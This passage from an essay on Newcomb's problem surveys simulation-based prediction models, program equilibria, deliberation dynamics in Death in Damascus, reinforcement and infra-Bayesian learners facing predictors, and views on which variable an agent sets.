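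The philosopher John Pollock argued for two-boxing in a similar way. Suppose the predictor bases its prediction on a gene, and you could find out which variant you have. You would take both boxes whatever the result, so you should take both without finding out. Arif Ahmed, a defender of EDT, replies that learning the result changes the problem. Your choice is evidence about what is in the box only until you know your variant, so different choices can be rational before and after you learn it. This reply is consistent, and Neal's examples don't refute it, but they add a full causal account of the predictor's success in which the participant's own choice plays no part.

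A 1992 experiment by Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky suggests that many people would take one box even so. They told 40 volunteers that a computer program had predicted their choices from their answers to earlier questions. According to the experimenters, 92% of those who took one box had found the prize in it, compared with 17% of those who took both. There was no such program. Of the volunteers, 65% took one box. Shafir and Tversky later found that a simple rule based on the earlier answers would have correctly identified 70% of the one-boxers and 71% of the two-boxers. Neal thinks these figures are probably too high, because the two chose the rule and tested it on the same 40 people.

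Neal doubts that statistics alone could make a predictor almost perfect, say 99.99% accurate. A person's choice might depend on whether a particular memory comes to mind, or on whether her pencil breaks during a calculation. Only a detailed simulation could capture such things, and he isn't sure that one is possible, since quantum physics rules out an exact copy of a person's physical state. He therefore thinks CDT is right in every case. If a predictor is so accurate that one-boxing seems obviously correct, it must be simulating people, and then CDT also recommends taking one box.

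On this account, accuracy matters only as a clue to how the predictor works. But a predictor might also be accurate by reasoning about the agent's program without running it. She then couldn't be in a simulated run, so CDT would recommend taking both boxes however accurate the predictor was, while FDT would still recommend taking one. The two-run model therefore makes CDT and FDT agree only when the predictor produces something the agent might be.

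### Several simulations and a reason to randomise

A predictor whose simulations are imperfect might run several and predict the majority choice. Neal analyses the case of three simulations. He considers only agents who deliberately randomise, taking one box with probability p, and assumes that every run uses the same p but gets its own random result. He sets aside Nozick's rule against random choices, which he finds unmotivated.

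To see why randomising could help, suppose that the agent is certain to take one box in every other run. If her current run is one of the three simulations, her vote changes nothing, because the other two simulations already form a majority. If it is the real run, which has a probability of 1/4, taking both boxes gains her $1,000. Taking both boxes therefore has an expected gain of $250, so she should do it. But if she reasoned this way in every run, the large box would be empty.

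The best p lies in between. At least two of the three simulations take one box with probability q = 3p²(1 − p) + p³, so the real agent's expected winnings are $1,000,000 × q + $1,000 × (1 − p). These are highest when p(1 − p) = 1/6000, which gives:

- p = 0.999833306, the probability of taking one box
- q = 0.999999917, the probability that the large box is full
- 0.999833222, the predictor's accuracy
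- $1,000,000.08, the expected winnings.

The gain over always taking one box is eight cents. Neal's point is that there is a gain at all, which there couldn't be if all four runs had to make the same choice. The agent also has no reason to depart from this p once she is choosing. Her vote matters only if the other two simulations disagree, which has probability 2p(1 − p). The difference in value between one box and both is therefore

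(3/4) × 2p(1 − p) × $1,000,000 − (1/4) × $1,000,

which is zero at the same p. If she considered a slightly higher p, taking both boxes would look better, and with a slightly lower p, taking one would.

There is also a second, much worse stable answer. If the agent is sure that every other run will take both boxes, her vote again changes nothing, and taking one box would cost her $250 on average. A CDT agent with that expectation takes both boxes in every run and ends up with $1,000. So with three simulations, CDT's recommendation depends on what she expects of the other runs, just as the outcome for the matching agent in the loop model depended on which solution the modeller chose. With a single simulation, CDT recommended one box whatever she expected.

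### Simulations inside simulations

In the transparent Newcomb problem, the predictor has to choose whether the simulated agent sees a full or an empty box. In Drescher's version, the prediction is about what the agent would do on seeing a full box, so one simulation with a full box is enough.

This changes CDT's advice. An agent who sees an empty box knows that she is real, so she takes both boxes. An agent who sees a full box may be the simulation. If she is, taking only that box ensures that the real agent also finds it full, which is worth at least $999,000 to her. If she is real, it costs her $1,000. She should take only the full box as long as her credence that she is the simulation is above 1/1000, and that credence should be at least one half, since the simulation always sees a full box and the real agent may not. So a CDT agent who cares about the real agent's money takes one box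 if it is full and both if it is empty. FDT chose the same policy, but it did so by setting the whole policy without using what the agent sees, whereas here she uses what she sees and sets only her own act.

A predictor that wants to predict the act itself has a harder job. It should show the simulation the box that the real agent will see, but the contents of that box are what it is trying to work out. It could run another simulation to find out, and another inside that one. To finish, it has to stop somewhere and guess. (This assumes that the predictor can afford to run the agent at all, which a predictor weaker than the agent can't.)

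Suppose there are n simulated runs. The first sees a box filled according to the guess, each later run sees a box filled according to what the run before it took, and the real agent sees a box filled according to run n. The four agents of the loop model then fare as follows, for any n of at least 1:

| Agent's response | If the guess is "one box" | If the guess is "two boxes" |
|---|---|---|
| Always one box | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
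| Always both boxes | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Match the prediction | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Contradict the prediction | $0 if n is odd, $1,001,000 if n is even | $1,001,000 if n is odd, $0 if n is even |

One simulated run is enough to correct a wrong guess about either of the first two agents. Without one, an agent who always takes both boxes would get $1,001,000 if the predictor guessed "one box".

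The matching agent repeats the guess at every level, so the prediction is always right, but only because the agent copies it. Adding more runs doesn't change this. The loop model had two solutions for this agent, and the guess determines which one results.

The contradicting agent's choice alternates from one level to the next. The loop model had no solution for her, but this model has exactly one for each guess and depth. The prediction is still always wrong, however many runs there are, so the predictor can't be 99% accurate about her.

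### Stopping at random

When two agents simulate each other, no one decides how deeply the simulations nest. Suppose that in the twin prisoner's dilemma each program can run the other, and each has the rule "do whatever the other program does against me". The first runs the second, which runs the first, and so on forever. The twins' problem has no earlier run for an act to influence unless the programs create one by simulating each other, and these programs never complete a simulation.

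In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) proposes a small change to the rule. The program cooperates immediately with some small probability ε, and otherwise simulates its opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move. When two such programs play each other, each level of simulation has probability ε of being the last, so the chain ends with probability 1. If ε is 0.01, there are 99 simulations on average, and the chance of more than 500 is below 1%. The last program in the chain cooperates and each earlier one copies that move, so the two programs always cooperate. Oesterheld likens this to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that begins by cooperating and then copies the opponent's previous move.

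No other program can do better against it. In the twins' game, mutual cooperation pays each player 2, mutual defection pays each 1, and defecting against a cooperator pays 3. If an opponent always defects, the program cooperates only when it stops at once, so with ε = 0.01 the opponent averages 0.01 × 3 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.02. An opponent that cooperates with probability c averages 1 + 2ε + c(1 − 2ε). This increases with c as long as ε is below one half, so the opponent should always cooperate.

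An older proposal was a program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. This also gives a stable agreement, but Oesterheld told Filan (2026), in episode *49* of the podcast AXRP, that a stray space in one of the programs would break it. His own program responds only to what its opponent does. He concedes that "robust" is an intuitive description here, without a formal definition.

We can apply the same rule to the boxes. Let the predictor write "one box" with chance 0.01 at each level and otherwise simulate the agent one level further down:

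| Agent's response | Chance that the prediction is "one box" | Is the prediction right? |
|---|---|---|
| Always one box | 1 | always |
| Always both boxes | 0.01 | 99% of the time |
| Match the prediction | 1 | always |
| Contradict the prediction | 0.5025 | never |

For the last row, let x be the chance that the prediction is "one box". The predictor makes that prediction if it stops at once, or if it simulates an agent who sees an empty box, so x = 0.01 + 0.99 × (1 − x), which gives x = 1/1.99. Random stopping removes the dependence on whether n is odd or even, but the predictor is still wrong about this agent every time. The outcome can also still depend on what the predictor guesses when it stops. If it guessed "two boxes", the matching agent would always get $1,000, however small the chance of stopping.

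With three players, random stopping can fail to end the simulations. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) show that if each program simulates both of the others with probability 1 − ε, each run starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average. With ε = 0.01 that is 1.98, so the number of runs tends to grow instead of dying out. They solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers. The sequence determines how many levels of simulation there will be, and each program passes a shortened version to the programs it simulates, so they always have fewer levels left to run. These programs can sustain any achievable outcome that gives each player more than the others could hold her to. Cooper and colleagues also prove that without shared random numbers, programs that rely on simulation can't sustain some of the outcomes that programs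 comparing source code can.

### Simulating both players together

Kovarik and colleagues get a similar result by having a separate device, rather than the programs themselves, simulate both agents together. The agents see the simulation's outcome before they choose.

A single simulation of this kind doesn't help, because agents can tell whether they are real by whether they have watched one. The real agents know that what they do now can't affect what the other does, so they defect. The device therefore has to be recursive, so that the simulated agents also watch a simulation before they choose. To keep the recursion from going on forever, the device rejects each request for a simulation with a small probability, say 1%. The agents at the deepest level choose first, without having watched a simulation. Those one level up see that choice and make their own, and so on up to the real agents,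 whose choices are the only ones with payoffs.

However many simulations an agent has watched, there may be more levels above her. Kovarik and colleagues show that the probability of being exactly n levels below reality is 0.99ⁿ × 0.01, so the probability that she is real is 0.01. Suppose both agents follow the policy of cooperating until they see a defection at any deeper level, and defecting after that. An agent who has seen only cooperation can then compare:

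- Cooperate: the real agents will cooperate too, and she gets 2.
- Defect: she gets 3 if she is real, and otherwise the real agents will both defect and she gets 1. On average this is 0.01 × 3 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.02.

She should cooperate, because another agent may be watching. With these payoffs, cooperating is better whenever the chance of a further simulation is above one half. This is ordinary CDT, as in Neal's two-run model, so the agents needn't hold any particular view about Newcomb's problem.

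The main theorem is that this game is equivalent to playing the original game repeatedly, with a 99% chance of another round after each one. The deepest simulation corresponds to the first round and the real choice to the last. Players receive payoffs in every round of the repeated game, but only in the last round of this one. The chance that round k is the last is always 1% of the chance of reaching round k, so after rescaling, every pair of policies has the same expected payoffs in both games.

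The equivalence allows bad outcomes as well as good ones. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, and one agent can extort the other, for example by insisting on defecting against a cooperator whenever the number of deeper simulations is divisible by ten. Kovarik and colleagues expect people to use such a device only if they all expect to gain from it, since each person would have to hand her decision to a program the device can run.

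A known limit on the depth of simulation also undermines cooperation, which requires that no agent ever be sure she is the last to choose. Agents who have watched the maximum number of simulations know that they are real, so they defect. Agents who have watched one fewer can foresee this, so they have no reason to cooperate either, and the same reasoning applies at every level down to the deepest. Cooperation usually fails in the same way when a prisoner's dilemma is repeated a fixed number of times.

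## Unrolling the loop over steps of deliberation or learning

An agent can also deliberate in a loop: she reaches a conclusion about what she will do, treats it as evidence of what the predictor foresaw, and reconsiders. To unroll this, a modeller gives each step its own variables: her belief about the prediction at step 1, her leaning at step 1, her belief at step 2, and so on. The prediction stays fixed while her beliefs about it change. Each belief depends on the step before, so the graph has no loop. If a step returns the value it was given, the process has reached a fixed point, which is also a solution of the original loop.

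The same model applies to a program that faces a predictor many times and adjusts after each round, except that the predictions also change.

### Death in Damascus

Gibbard and Harper's *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1978) describes a man who meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised and says that he is coming for the man tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo, where Death finds him the next day and explains that their appointment had always been in Aleppo. Death works from a book written weeks ahead from very reliable predictions, and a person dies if and only if the book names the city he is in.

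Now put an agent in the man's place before he leaves, and let her know how the book works. Life is worth 1,000 to her, the trip to Aleppo costs 1, and the book is never wrong. Let x be her credence that she will go to Aleppo, which is then also her credence that the book says Aleppo. A CDT agent holds the book fixed, so she values her options as follows:

- Aleppo: 1,000 × (1 − x) − 1
- Damascus: 1,000 × x

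The two are equal at x = 0.4995. If x is 0.6, Aleppo is worth 399 and Damascus 600, so she concludes that she should stay. But this conclusion is news about the book, and it lowers x. Once x has fallen to 0.3, Aleppo is worth 699 and Damascus 300, so she should go. Above or below 0.4995, her latest conclusion undermines itself. (A book that is right 99% of the time hardly moves the balance point.)

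CDT has no such trouble in Newcomb's problem, where further thought only makes the agent surer that she will take both boxes.

### Moving towards a resting point

Armendt's *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* (2019) explains the philosopher Brian Skyrms's account of how such an agent's credences might move. The agent's status quo at each moment is the value she currently expects from the whole problem. At x = 0.3 it is 0.3 × 699 + 0.7 × 300 = 419.7. Dynamics that "seek the good" raise her credence only in acts that look better than the status quo, here going to Aleppo. She then revises her beliefs about the book to match and recalculates. At 0.4995 neither city looks better than the status quo, so she has no reason to change her credences.

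Writers who accept these dynamics disagree about what the resting point is for.

Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, starts from the principle that a rational person should not be able to foresee regretting her decision. A CDT agent who settles on either city violates it, because she would prefer the other one as soon as she had decided. So Arntzenius lets her make a "mixed decision", which means that she has certain credences in her acts when deliberation ends, not that she tosses a coin. In our example, her credence in going to Aleppo is then 0.4995. Such a resting point always exists if the numbers of acts and situations are finite and her updating rule is continuous, by the same kind of fixed-point argument that guaranteed a solution in chances for the loop. Arntzenius then drops the steps of deliberation, because he holds that an ideally rational person is always at a resting point already,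 and at one with the highest utility if there are several. He admits that this is odd, since decision theory would then assess people's credences about their acts and not the acts.

James Joyce models deliberation as a series of steps. He argues that an agent must use all the relevant information that is freely available before she chooses, and that deliberation keeps giving her more until her beliefs about what she will do stop changing. At that point, the remaining options are equally good and she may pick any of them.

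Armendt requires less, because he thinks CDT evaluates her options by her current beliefs at any stage of deliberation. If she stops at x = 0.3 because thinking takes effort or time has run out, she should go to Aleppo. If she reaches the resting point, she can break the tie however she likes. Armendt thinks all three views support the same shortcut in practice, which is to just pick an option once you recognise a problem of this kind.

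A resting point needn't be anywhere near one half. Arntzenius borrows an example from Andy Egan in which Johnny can push a button that kills all psychopaths. He gains 10 if he pushes it and isn't one, loses 100 if he is one, and gets 0 if he leaves it alone. He thinks that 90% of people who would push it are psychopaths and that nobody who wouldn't is. At first he gives himself a 1% chance of being a psychopath, so pushing is worth 8.9. If he becomes sure that he will push, it is worth −89. Pushing breaks even when his credence that he is a psychopath is 1/11, and his credence that he will push is then 10/99, or about 0.10. (Arntzenius gives 9/110 and 10/110, but at those credences pushing would still be worth 1, so Johnny would not be at rest.)

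Egan used cases like this against CDT because, given Johnny's initial beliefs, it recommends pushing, which most people feel is irrational. Armendt answers that Egan judges CDT by advice based on beliefs Johnny no longer has. After one step of reflection, CDT recommends leaving the button alone, and that step probably explains why pushing feels irrational. A further step would make pushing look good again, so there is no special reason to stop after the first. This is a fair defence of CDT's consistency, but it still leaves Johnny free to push at the resting point, and nine out of ten people who push will die.

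### What Death can foresee

At her resting point, the agent in Damascus values each city at 499.5, as though she had about an even chance of living. About half of such agents would survive if the book's prediction depended only on their state of mind, so that it named Aleppo with probability 0.4995 whichever city they later picked. But in the original story the book predicts the act itself, so they all die.

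*Death in Damascus*, an article on LessWrong, records that Eliezer Yudkowsky put a version of this to Joyce in conversation. Besides choosing a city, the agent is offered a ticket that costs $1 and pays $11 if she survives. She thinks she is about as likely to survive as not, so she buys the ticket, but nobody in her position ever collects. Her credences about her act and about the book are each reasonable, but her calculation ignores the fact that the act and the book always match. The loop model went wrong in the same way when it replaced acts and predictions with separate chances. An EDT agent avoids this mistake. She expects to die in either city, so she stays in Damascus and saves the cost of the trip.

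The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz raises the same difficulty for Skyrms's model. Something must eventually turn the agent's indecision into an act, and if Death can foresee which act it will be, being undecided is arguably no better for her than having decided.

Suppose that for a small fee the agent could let a coin choose the city, and that Death can't foresee the toss. Half the time she would escape, and half the time she would pay for the trip, so the toss is worth 499.5 minus the fee. She won't pay for it, because at the resting point she already values each city at 499.5. But if Death can foresee how she breaks ties, she has turned down a half chance of living because she wrongly thought she already had one. *Dicing with death*, an essay that compares CDT and EDT under four assumptions about what Death can predict, finds that EDT seems to do better under one, CDT does better under two,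 and they do equally well under the fourth.

Some objections also target mixed decisions in particular. In *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, Plommer (2015) argues that in many of these cases Arntzenius's proposal, and a similar one by David Wallace, depend on an incorrect way of calculating expected utility. Plommer tentatively prefers Joyce's account. Paul Weirich imagined a Death who hunts down anyone who randomises. A predictor might likewise pay people only if their final credences are strictly between 0 and 1. Arntzenius has to exclude this predictor because its behaviour changes abruptly at 0 and 1, and his proof requires continuity. He argues that the laws of physics are probably continuous, so nobody could build such a predictor.

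### Evidential deliberation about the boxes

EDT agents can also deliberate in steps, and in Newcomb's problem their deliberation may end in a strange state. Huttegger explains how Skyrms turned Eells's metatickle argument into a deliberative process and got a different result from Eells's.

Let x now be the agent's credence that she will take both boxes, and let the gap be the probability of a full box given one-boxing minus its probability given two-boxing. For an EDT agent, taking one box is better by $1,000,000 × gap − $1,000, so she leans towards it whenever the gap exceeds 0.001. Skyrms assumed that the gap closes as she becomes certain of either act. For illustration, let the gap be proportional to x(1 − x), with a value of 0.98 when x is one half. If she starts there, she leans towards one box and x falls, but the gap falls too. It reaches 0.001 when x is about 0.00026. If x went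 any lower, taking both would look better and x would rise again. She therefore settles at 99.97% confidence that she will take one box, still with what Skyrms called "nagging Eellsian doubts". An agent who starts out almost certain that she will take both boxes ends up taking both.

Huttegger thinks the agent stops deliberating too soon. At Skyrms's resting point the two acts are tied, but they are still evidence about the box, so she may have more to learn about herself. He therefore lets the gap keep closing for as long as any of it remains, even when the acts are tied. Once the gap falls below 0.001, two-boxing has the higher expected utility and x rises to 1, so EDT and CDT agree.

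This depends on how much introspection can reveal. If the agent believes the predictor knows something about how she decides that she can't discover by reflection, the gap may never narrow enough, and she may still take one box. Huttegger says such an agent doesn't see herself as acting with integrity, because she thinks something besides her beliefs, desires and decision rule influences her choice. She may find that uncomfortable to believe, but the predictor's long record of 99% accuracy would be some evidence for it.

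### A solution that the process never reaches

In these examples, the agent reaches a resting point because she adjusts a little at a time. Take the contradicting agent's equations from the loop model, p = 0.01 + 0.98q for the chance that the prediction is "one box" and q = 1 − p for the chance that she takes one, whose only solution is one half. Now run them as steps, so that she computes p from her current q and then sets her new q to 1 − p, beginning with q = 1:

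| Step | q, if accuracy is 0.99 | q, if accuracy is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.9802 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.0294 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.5663 | 1 |
| 194 | 0.5099 | 1 |

With an accuracy of 0.99, each step flips q to the other side of one half and shrinks its distance from one half by 2%, so q takes 194 steps to get within 0.01 of the solution. With a perfect predictor the distance never shrinks, and q swings between 0 and 1 forever. One half is still the solution, but an agent reaches it only by starting there.

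Taking smaller steps damps the oscillation. If she goes only halfway to 1 − p each time, the 0.99 case gives 0.505 after one step and 0.50005 after two, and the perfect predictor's case reaches one half immediately. But an agent in Damascus who becomes certain of whichever city currently looks better will oscillate forever, even if the book is only 99% accurate. Armendt notes that in Death in Damascus, continuous dynamics that seek the good are guaranteed to settle, whereas dynamics in separate steps may oscillate unless something damps them.

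Finding the solution of a loop doesn't show that anyone will reach it. A modeller who unrolls the loop has to specify a starting point and a rule for each step, and Newcomb's problem doesn't include either.

### Learning from rewards

A learning program does have a definite rule. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives rewards and adjusts its behaviour. A value-based learner estimates each action's value, usually takes the action with the highest estimate, and sometimes explores another. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) was the first systematic study of how such learners behave when rewards depend on their policy as well as their actions.

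Their practical example is a self-driving car. Suppose it chooses between careful and aggressive driving at random each day, and other drivers can't tell which kind of day it is. Careful driving may give better results. But if the manufacturer then sells thousands of cars that always drive carefully, people learn that they can cut in front of these cars, and the measured advantage shrinks.

In their model of Newcomb's problem, the learner's policy is a probability c of taking one box, and the predictor responds to c. The large box contains 10 with probability c and is otherwise empty, and the small box always contains 5. Hence:

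- One box is worth 10c.
- Both boxes are worth 10c + 5.
- The policy earns 5 + 5c on average.

The best policy is c = 1, which earns 10. But a learner that takes one box 95% of the time averages 9.5 when it takes one and 14.5 when it takes both, because the predictor is responding to its usual behaviour. Its estimates therefore favour taking both. As it takes both more often, the large box is full less often, but taking both still earns 5 more than taking one. At c = 0 it earns 5.

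Bell and colleagues prove that this is general. They call a policy ratifiable if every action it takes has the highest expected reward, given that the learner follows that policy. Their theorem says that if a value-based learner converges to a policy, that policy is ratifiable, provided that the learner eventually takes only the actions it rates highest and that its estimates become accurate if its policy settles. If some other action were better under the final policy, the learner would eventually rate it higher and change its policy. One-boxing is not ratifiable because, given that the learner one-boxes, taking both boxes would earn 15 instead of 10. The only ratifiable policy in their Newcomb problem is to take both boxes every time.

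This predictor reads the policy but can't foresee individual acts. Bell and colleagues observe that if a predictor foresees each act with a fixed accuracy, a learner faces an ordinary problem. In the running example, a program would then learn to take one box. Whether the learner one-boxes therefore depends on whether the predictor can foresee its experiments.

One-boxing can also survive if the learner stops experimenting. The learner then needs accurate estimates only for the actions it keeps taking, and its final policy has to meet a weaker condition, that all of those actions are equally good. Any policy that always takes the same action meets this condition automatically. A learner that stopped exploring early, while one-boxing looked best, could therefore keep collecting 10 for ever because it never found out about the 15.

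A problem can have more than one ratifiable policy. For example, a learner might play a coordination game against an opponent who follows the same policy, where each gets 2 if both play the first action, 1 if both play the second, and nothing otherwise. Always playing the first action, always playing the second, and playing the first with probability 1/3 are all ratifiable.

### Learners that never settle

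Bell and colleagues use another fixed-point theorem to show that at least one ratifiable policy always exists if rewards change continuously with the policy. However, a learner may not reach one. In a version of Death in Damascus where both cities are equally good, the only ratifiable policy is an even mixture of the two, which is also the best policy. A common type of learner, called ε-greedy, takes its top-rated action except in a small, shrinking share of steps, when it experiments. It never mixes evenly, so it can't converge.

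Softmax learners can mix, because they choose each action with a probability that rises smoothly with its estimated value. The lower their "temperature", the more strongly they favour the best action. Bell and colleagues tested them on an uneven version of the problem, in which meeting Death in Aleppo is worth 5, meeting him in Damascus is worth 0, and avoiding him is worth 10. The only ratifiable policy is to go to Aleppo two-thirds of the time, which earns about 6.67 on average, whereas always going there would earn 5. They lowered the temperature as n^(−α), where n is the round number, and counted a run as successful if the learner valued Aleppo at 5.5 or more after 5,000 rounds. They ran 20,000 trials for each of a range of values of α, and 510,000 for each value on a finer grid from 0.5 to 0.55, where the success curve has a kink. The learners reliably found the mixture if the temperature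 fell slowly enough.

Slow cooling doesn't always help. Bell and colleagues constructed the Repellor Problem, a three-action problem whose only ratifiable policy mixes the three actions evenly. Near that policy, a softmax learner's experience pushes it further away, and they prove that the learner almost surely never converges. They suspect the same of a more natural game, rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who copies the learner's probabilities, where a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10. They have no proof, but in five runs, an ε-greedy learner that explored 1% of the time kept switching between actions, and each cycle took longer than the last.

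The frequency with which a learner takes each action may converge even if its policy never does. Bell and colleagues prove that, for learners that become almost deterministic, this can happen only if all the actions whose frequencies don't fall to zero are equally good when played constantly.

All of these learners choose policies but assign values to actions. Earlier work cited by Bell and colleagues found that learners that assign values to whole policies end up with the policy with the highest evidential expected utility. In the Newcomb example, such a learner would compare a value of 10 for always taking one box with 5 for always taking both. Bell and colleagues suggest that estimating reward as a function of the policy could avoid the failures they found, though they don't know how practical it would be.

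### Learners that plan for the worst

An ordinary Bayesian learner assigns probabilities to a list of hypotheses, each of which gives a definite probability for every possible outcome. Vanessa Kosoy said on the podcast AXRP in 2021 that this method fails with predictors, because a predictor that can simulate the learner is too complex to be one of the learner's hypotheses. She and Alex Appel developed an alternative called infra-Bayesianism, in which a hypothesis can be a set of probability distributions, without probabilities for which one is correct. The learner chooses the policy with the best worst case.

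Kosoy applies this to a learner who plays Newcomb's problem repeatedly. Under the hypothesis, a perfect predictor can make any prediction, but the learner receives infinite utility if a prediction ever proves false. The learner's observations never contradict this hypothesis, because the predictor is never wrong.

| Policy | Prediction: one box | Prediction: both boxes | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
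| Take one box | $1,000,000 | infinite | $1,000,000 |
| Take both boxes | infinite | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The learner takes one box. Without the infinite rewards, the worst case would be $0 for taking one box and $1,000 for taking both, so it would take both. Kosoy later replaced the infinite reward with an empty set of distributions, which represents an impossible event and has the same effect on the minimum.

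This method works only if the learner's own acts can show that a prediction is false. In Drescher's version of the transparent problem, a predictor that wrongly expects the learner to take both boxes on seeing the large box full leaves that box empty, and nothing the learner does next can prove the prediction false. Leaving the thousand therefore doesn't improve the worst case. The method does work if the prediction is instead about what the learner would do on seeing the large box empty. A learner that would take only the empty box can't be shown one, because taking only that box would falsify the prediction. Kosoy calls this condition pseudo-causality. It requires that outcomes don't depend on what the learner would do in situations that have probability zero.

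The infinite reward can also mislead a learner. If the predictor in the transparent problem predicts acts, the contradicting agent falsifies every prediction, so her policy's worst-case reward is infinite under this hypothesis. A learner that believed the hypothesis would adopt her policy and soon discover that the predictor wasn't perfect.

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built the first working learner of this type, for simple problems in which the state doesn't change, in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. They represented the predictor directly as a function of the policy. If the agent takes one box with probability c and the predictor's accuracy is a, the predictor forecasts one-boxing with probability c(2a − 1) + (1 − a). For a = 0.99 this is 0.01 + 0.98c, the equation from the loop model. The agent calculates the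 expected reward of each policy on a grid and chooses the best.

Aryal and colleagues tested this with $10 in the large box and $1 in the small one, averaging over 1,000 episodes at each accuracy. The agent took one box when the accuracy was above 0.55 and both when it was below, which is optimal. But they had given it the payoffs, the accuracy and the formula, so it had nothing to learn. The test shows that the program calculates correctly once someone has specified that the prediction depends on its policy. They did not run a classical learner on the problem. They contrast their agent with CDT, but acknowledge that an EDT agent would make the same choices.

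Their comparison with classical learners comes from a gambling problem that has no predictor. One of two levers pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. In "risky" worlds, the better lever also has some chance of costing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian learner assigns no probability to being in a risky world. Regret is the expected reward lost compared with a player who knows everything:

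| Share of risky worlds | Learner | Median regret | 95th percentile | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 609.6 | 960 | 65% |
| 1% | infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 40 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 0.4 | 4.8 | 1.5% |

The infra-Bayesian learner does far better than a Bayesian learner that badly underestimates the danger, but no better than one with accurate expectations. In mostly safe worlds, its caution leads to about a hundred times the Bayesian learner's regret in the median run.

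## Deciding which variable the agent sets

A causal graph shows what would change if someone set one of its variables, but not which variable a person sets when she chooses. In Spohn's graph, an agent who chooses one box gains $979,000 if she can set her decision, but loses $1,000 if she can set only her act. The arrows are the same in both cases, so a modeller who has settled on a graph still has to specify which variable the agent sets.

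### Two ways to divide up the probabilities

Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, argue that one-boxers and two-boxers are playing different games. There are two ways to write the probability of an act and a prediction occurring together:

- Pr(D) × Pr(P | D)
- Pr(P) × Pr(D | P)

One-boxers use the upper line, in which the predictor fixes Pr(P | D), its accuracy, and the agent chooses Pr(D). At 99% accuracy, she does best by taking one box with certainty, for an expected $990,000.

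Two-boxers use the lower line, where the predictor fixes Pr(P) and the agent chooses Pr(D | P). She doesn't know the prediction, so she has to choose the same probabilities for both values of P. She then does best by taking both boxes, whatever the chance q that the prediction is "one box", as in the dominance argument.

Each calculation is correct for its own game, but Wolpert and Benford prove that nobody can play both games at once. Suppose the agent wants to take both boxes with chance 3/4, whatever the prediction, and the predictor is 99% accurate. Out of 10,000 such agents:

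| | Take one box | Take both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction: one box | 2,475 | 75 |
| Prediction: two boxes | 25 | 7,425 |

In the top row 2.9% of agents take both boxes, and in the bottom row 99.7% do, although the agent wanted 75% in each. If an agent mixes the two acts, the percentages are equal only when the predictor is right half the time. They are also equal if the agent is certain to take one box or certain to take both, and of these agents the one-boxers do better.

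Conversely, if the agent chooses independently of the prediction, the predictor is right about a share q of one-boxers and a share 1 − q of two-boxers, so it can't be right about more than half of both one-boxers and two-boxers. The longer version of the paper, also called *What does Newcomb's Paradox Teach us?*, calls a game "over-played" when some combination of the players' choices would break the laws of probability. It concludes that Newcomb's problem isn't fully specified until someone says which game the agent is in.

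Which variable the agent sets can matter a great deal to her. In one variant, she picks the game before she picks the boxes. Against a perfect predictor, the one-boxers' game is worth $1,000,000, so she should prefer the two-boxers' game only if the chance that the predictor predicts "one box" is above 99.9%.

Neither formula includes time, so Wolpert and Benford say their analysis would still hold if the "prediction" came after the choice. The predictor could then watch what the agent takes. An agent who still insisted her choice was independent of the prediction would have to believe she could hide the choice from an observer.

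Neal replies that the two-boxers' game, as described, leaves out the defining feature of Newcomb's problem, a predictor with some skill. He adds that an act and a prediction can be statistically dependent even when the act doesn't affect the prediction. A CDT agent can accept every number in the table above, but when she works out what each act would bring about, she uses the overall chance of a full box rather than the chance given her act.

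Neal is right about what two-boxers believe. Wolpert and Benford consider it an advantage that their analysis doesn't use causation, but without causation they can't state the two-boxer's claim. They are still right to demand that the modeller say who sets what.

### Acts as interventions

Meek and Glymour (1994) offer a causal version of the same diagnosis in *Conditioning and Intervening*. They think much of the dispute between EDT and CDT is misplaced, because both sides could follow the same rule: choose the option with the highest expected payoff, conditional on that option. The two sides disagree about whether to condition on the act itself or on an intervention that brings it about.

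Adding a variable I to Eells's graph, with an arrow from I to the act and no arrows into I, shows the difference. I represents the agent's own intervention, which can set the act to either value. Causal models of this kind obey the causal Markov condition, which implies that two variables are independent unless one causes the other, they share a cause, or we have conditioned on a common effect. None of these holds for I and the prediction. If the chance of a full box is 0.5, it stays at 0.5 conditional on either intervention, so taking both boxes is worth $501,000 and taking one is worth $500,000. Conditional on the act, taking both is still worth $11,000 and taking one is still worth $990,000.

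In *Conditioning, intervening, and decision*, Hitchcock (2015) takes up the proposal and extends it to agents with crystal balls or time machines. In his view, the causal decision theorist replaces the vague question "What should I do?" with a precise one: if I were to intervene on my act, which value would have the highest expected payoff?

Stern says in *The Chances of Choices* that the agent in Newcomb's problem has no reason to think she is intervening. To think so, she would have to believe that the predictor can't predict her, and she knows how accurate it has been. Stern says an interventionist could reply that only interventions are genuine choices, and that the standards of rationality apply only to genuine choices. On this view, the agent should set aside the likely case, in which she isn't really choosing, and choose as if she were intervening, however unlikely that is.

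In that unlikely case the predictor has no skill at all. So this is the game that Neal objected to, except that the interventionist doesn't claim that the agent is actually in it. An agent who has every reason to think herself predictable may well ask why she should take advice meant for someone who isn't. (In an earlier paper, Stern (2019), in *Decision and Intervention*, finds that the most natural extension of Meek and Glymour's framework fails, and offers a generalisation of his own theory instead.)

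### Where an intervention could come from

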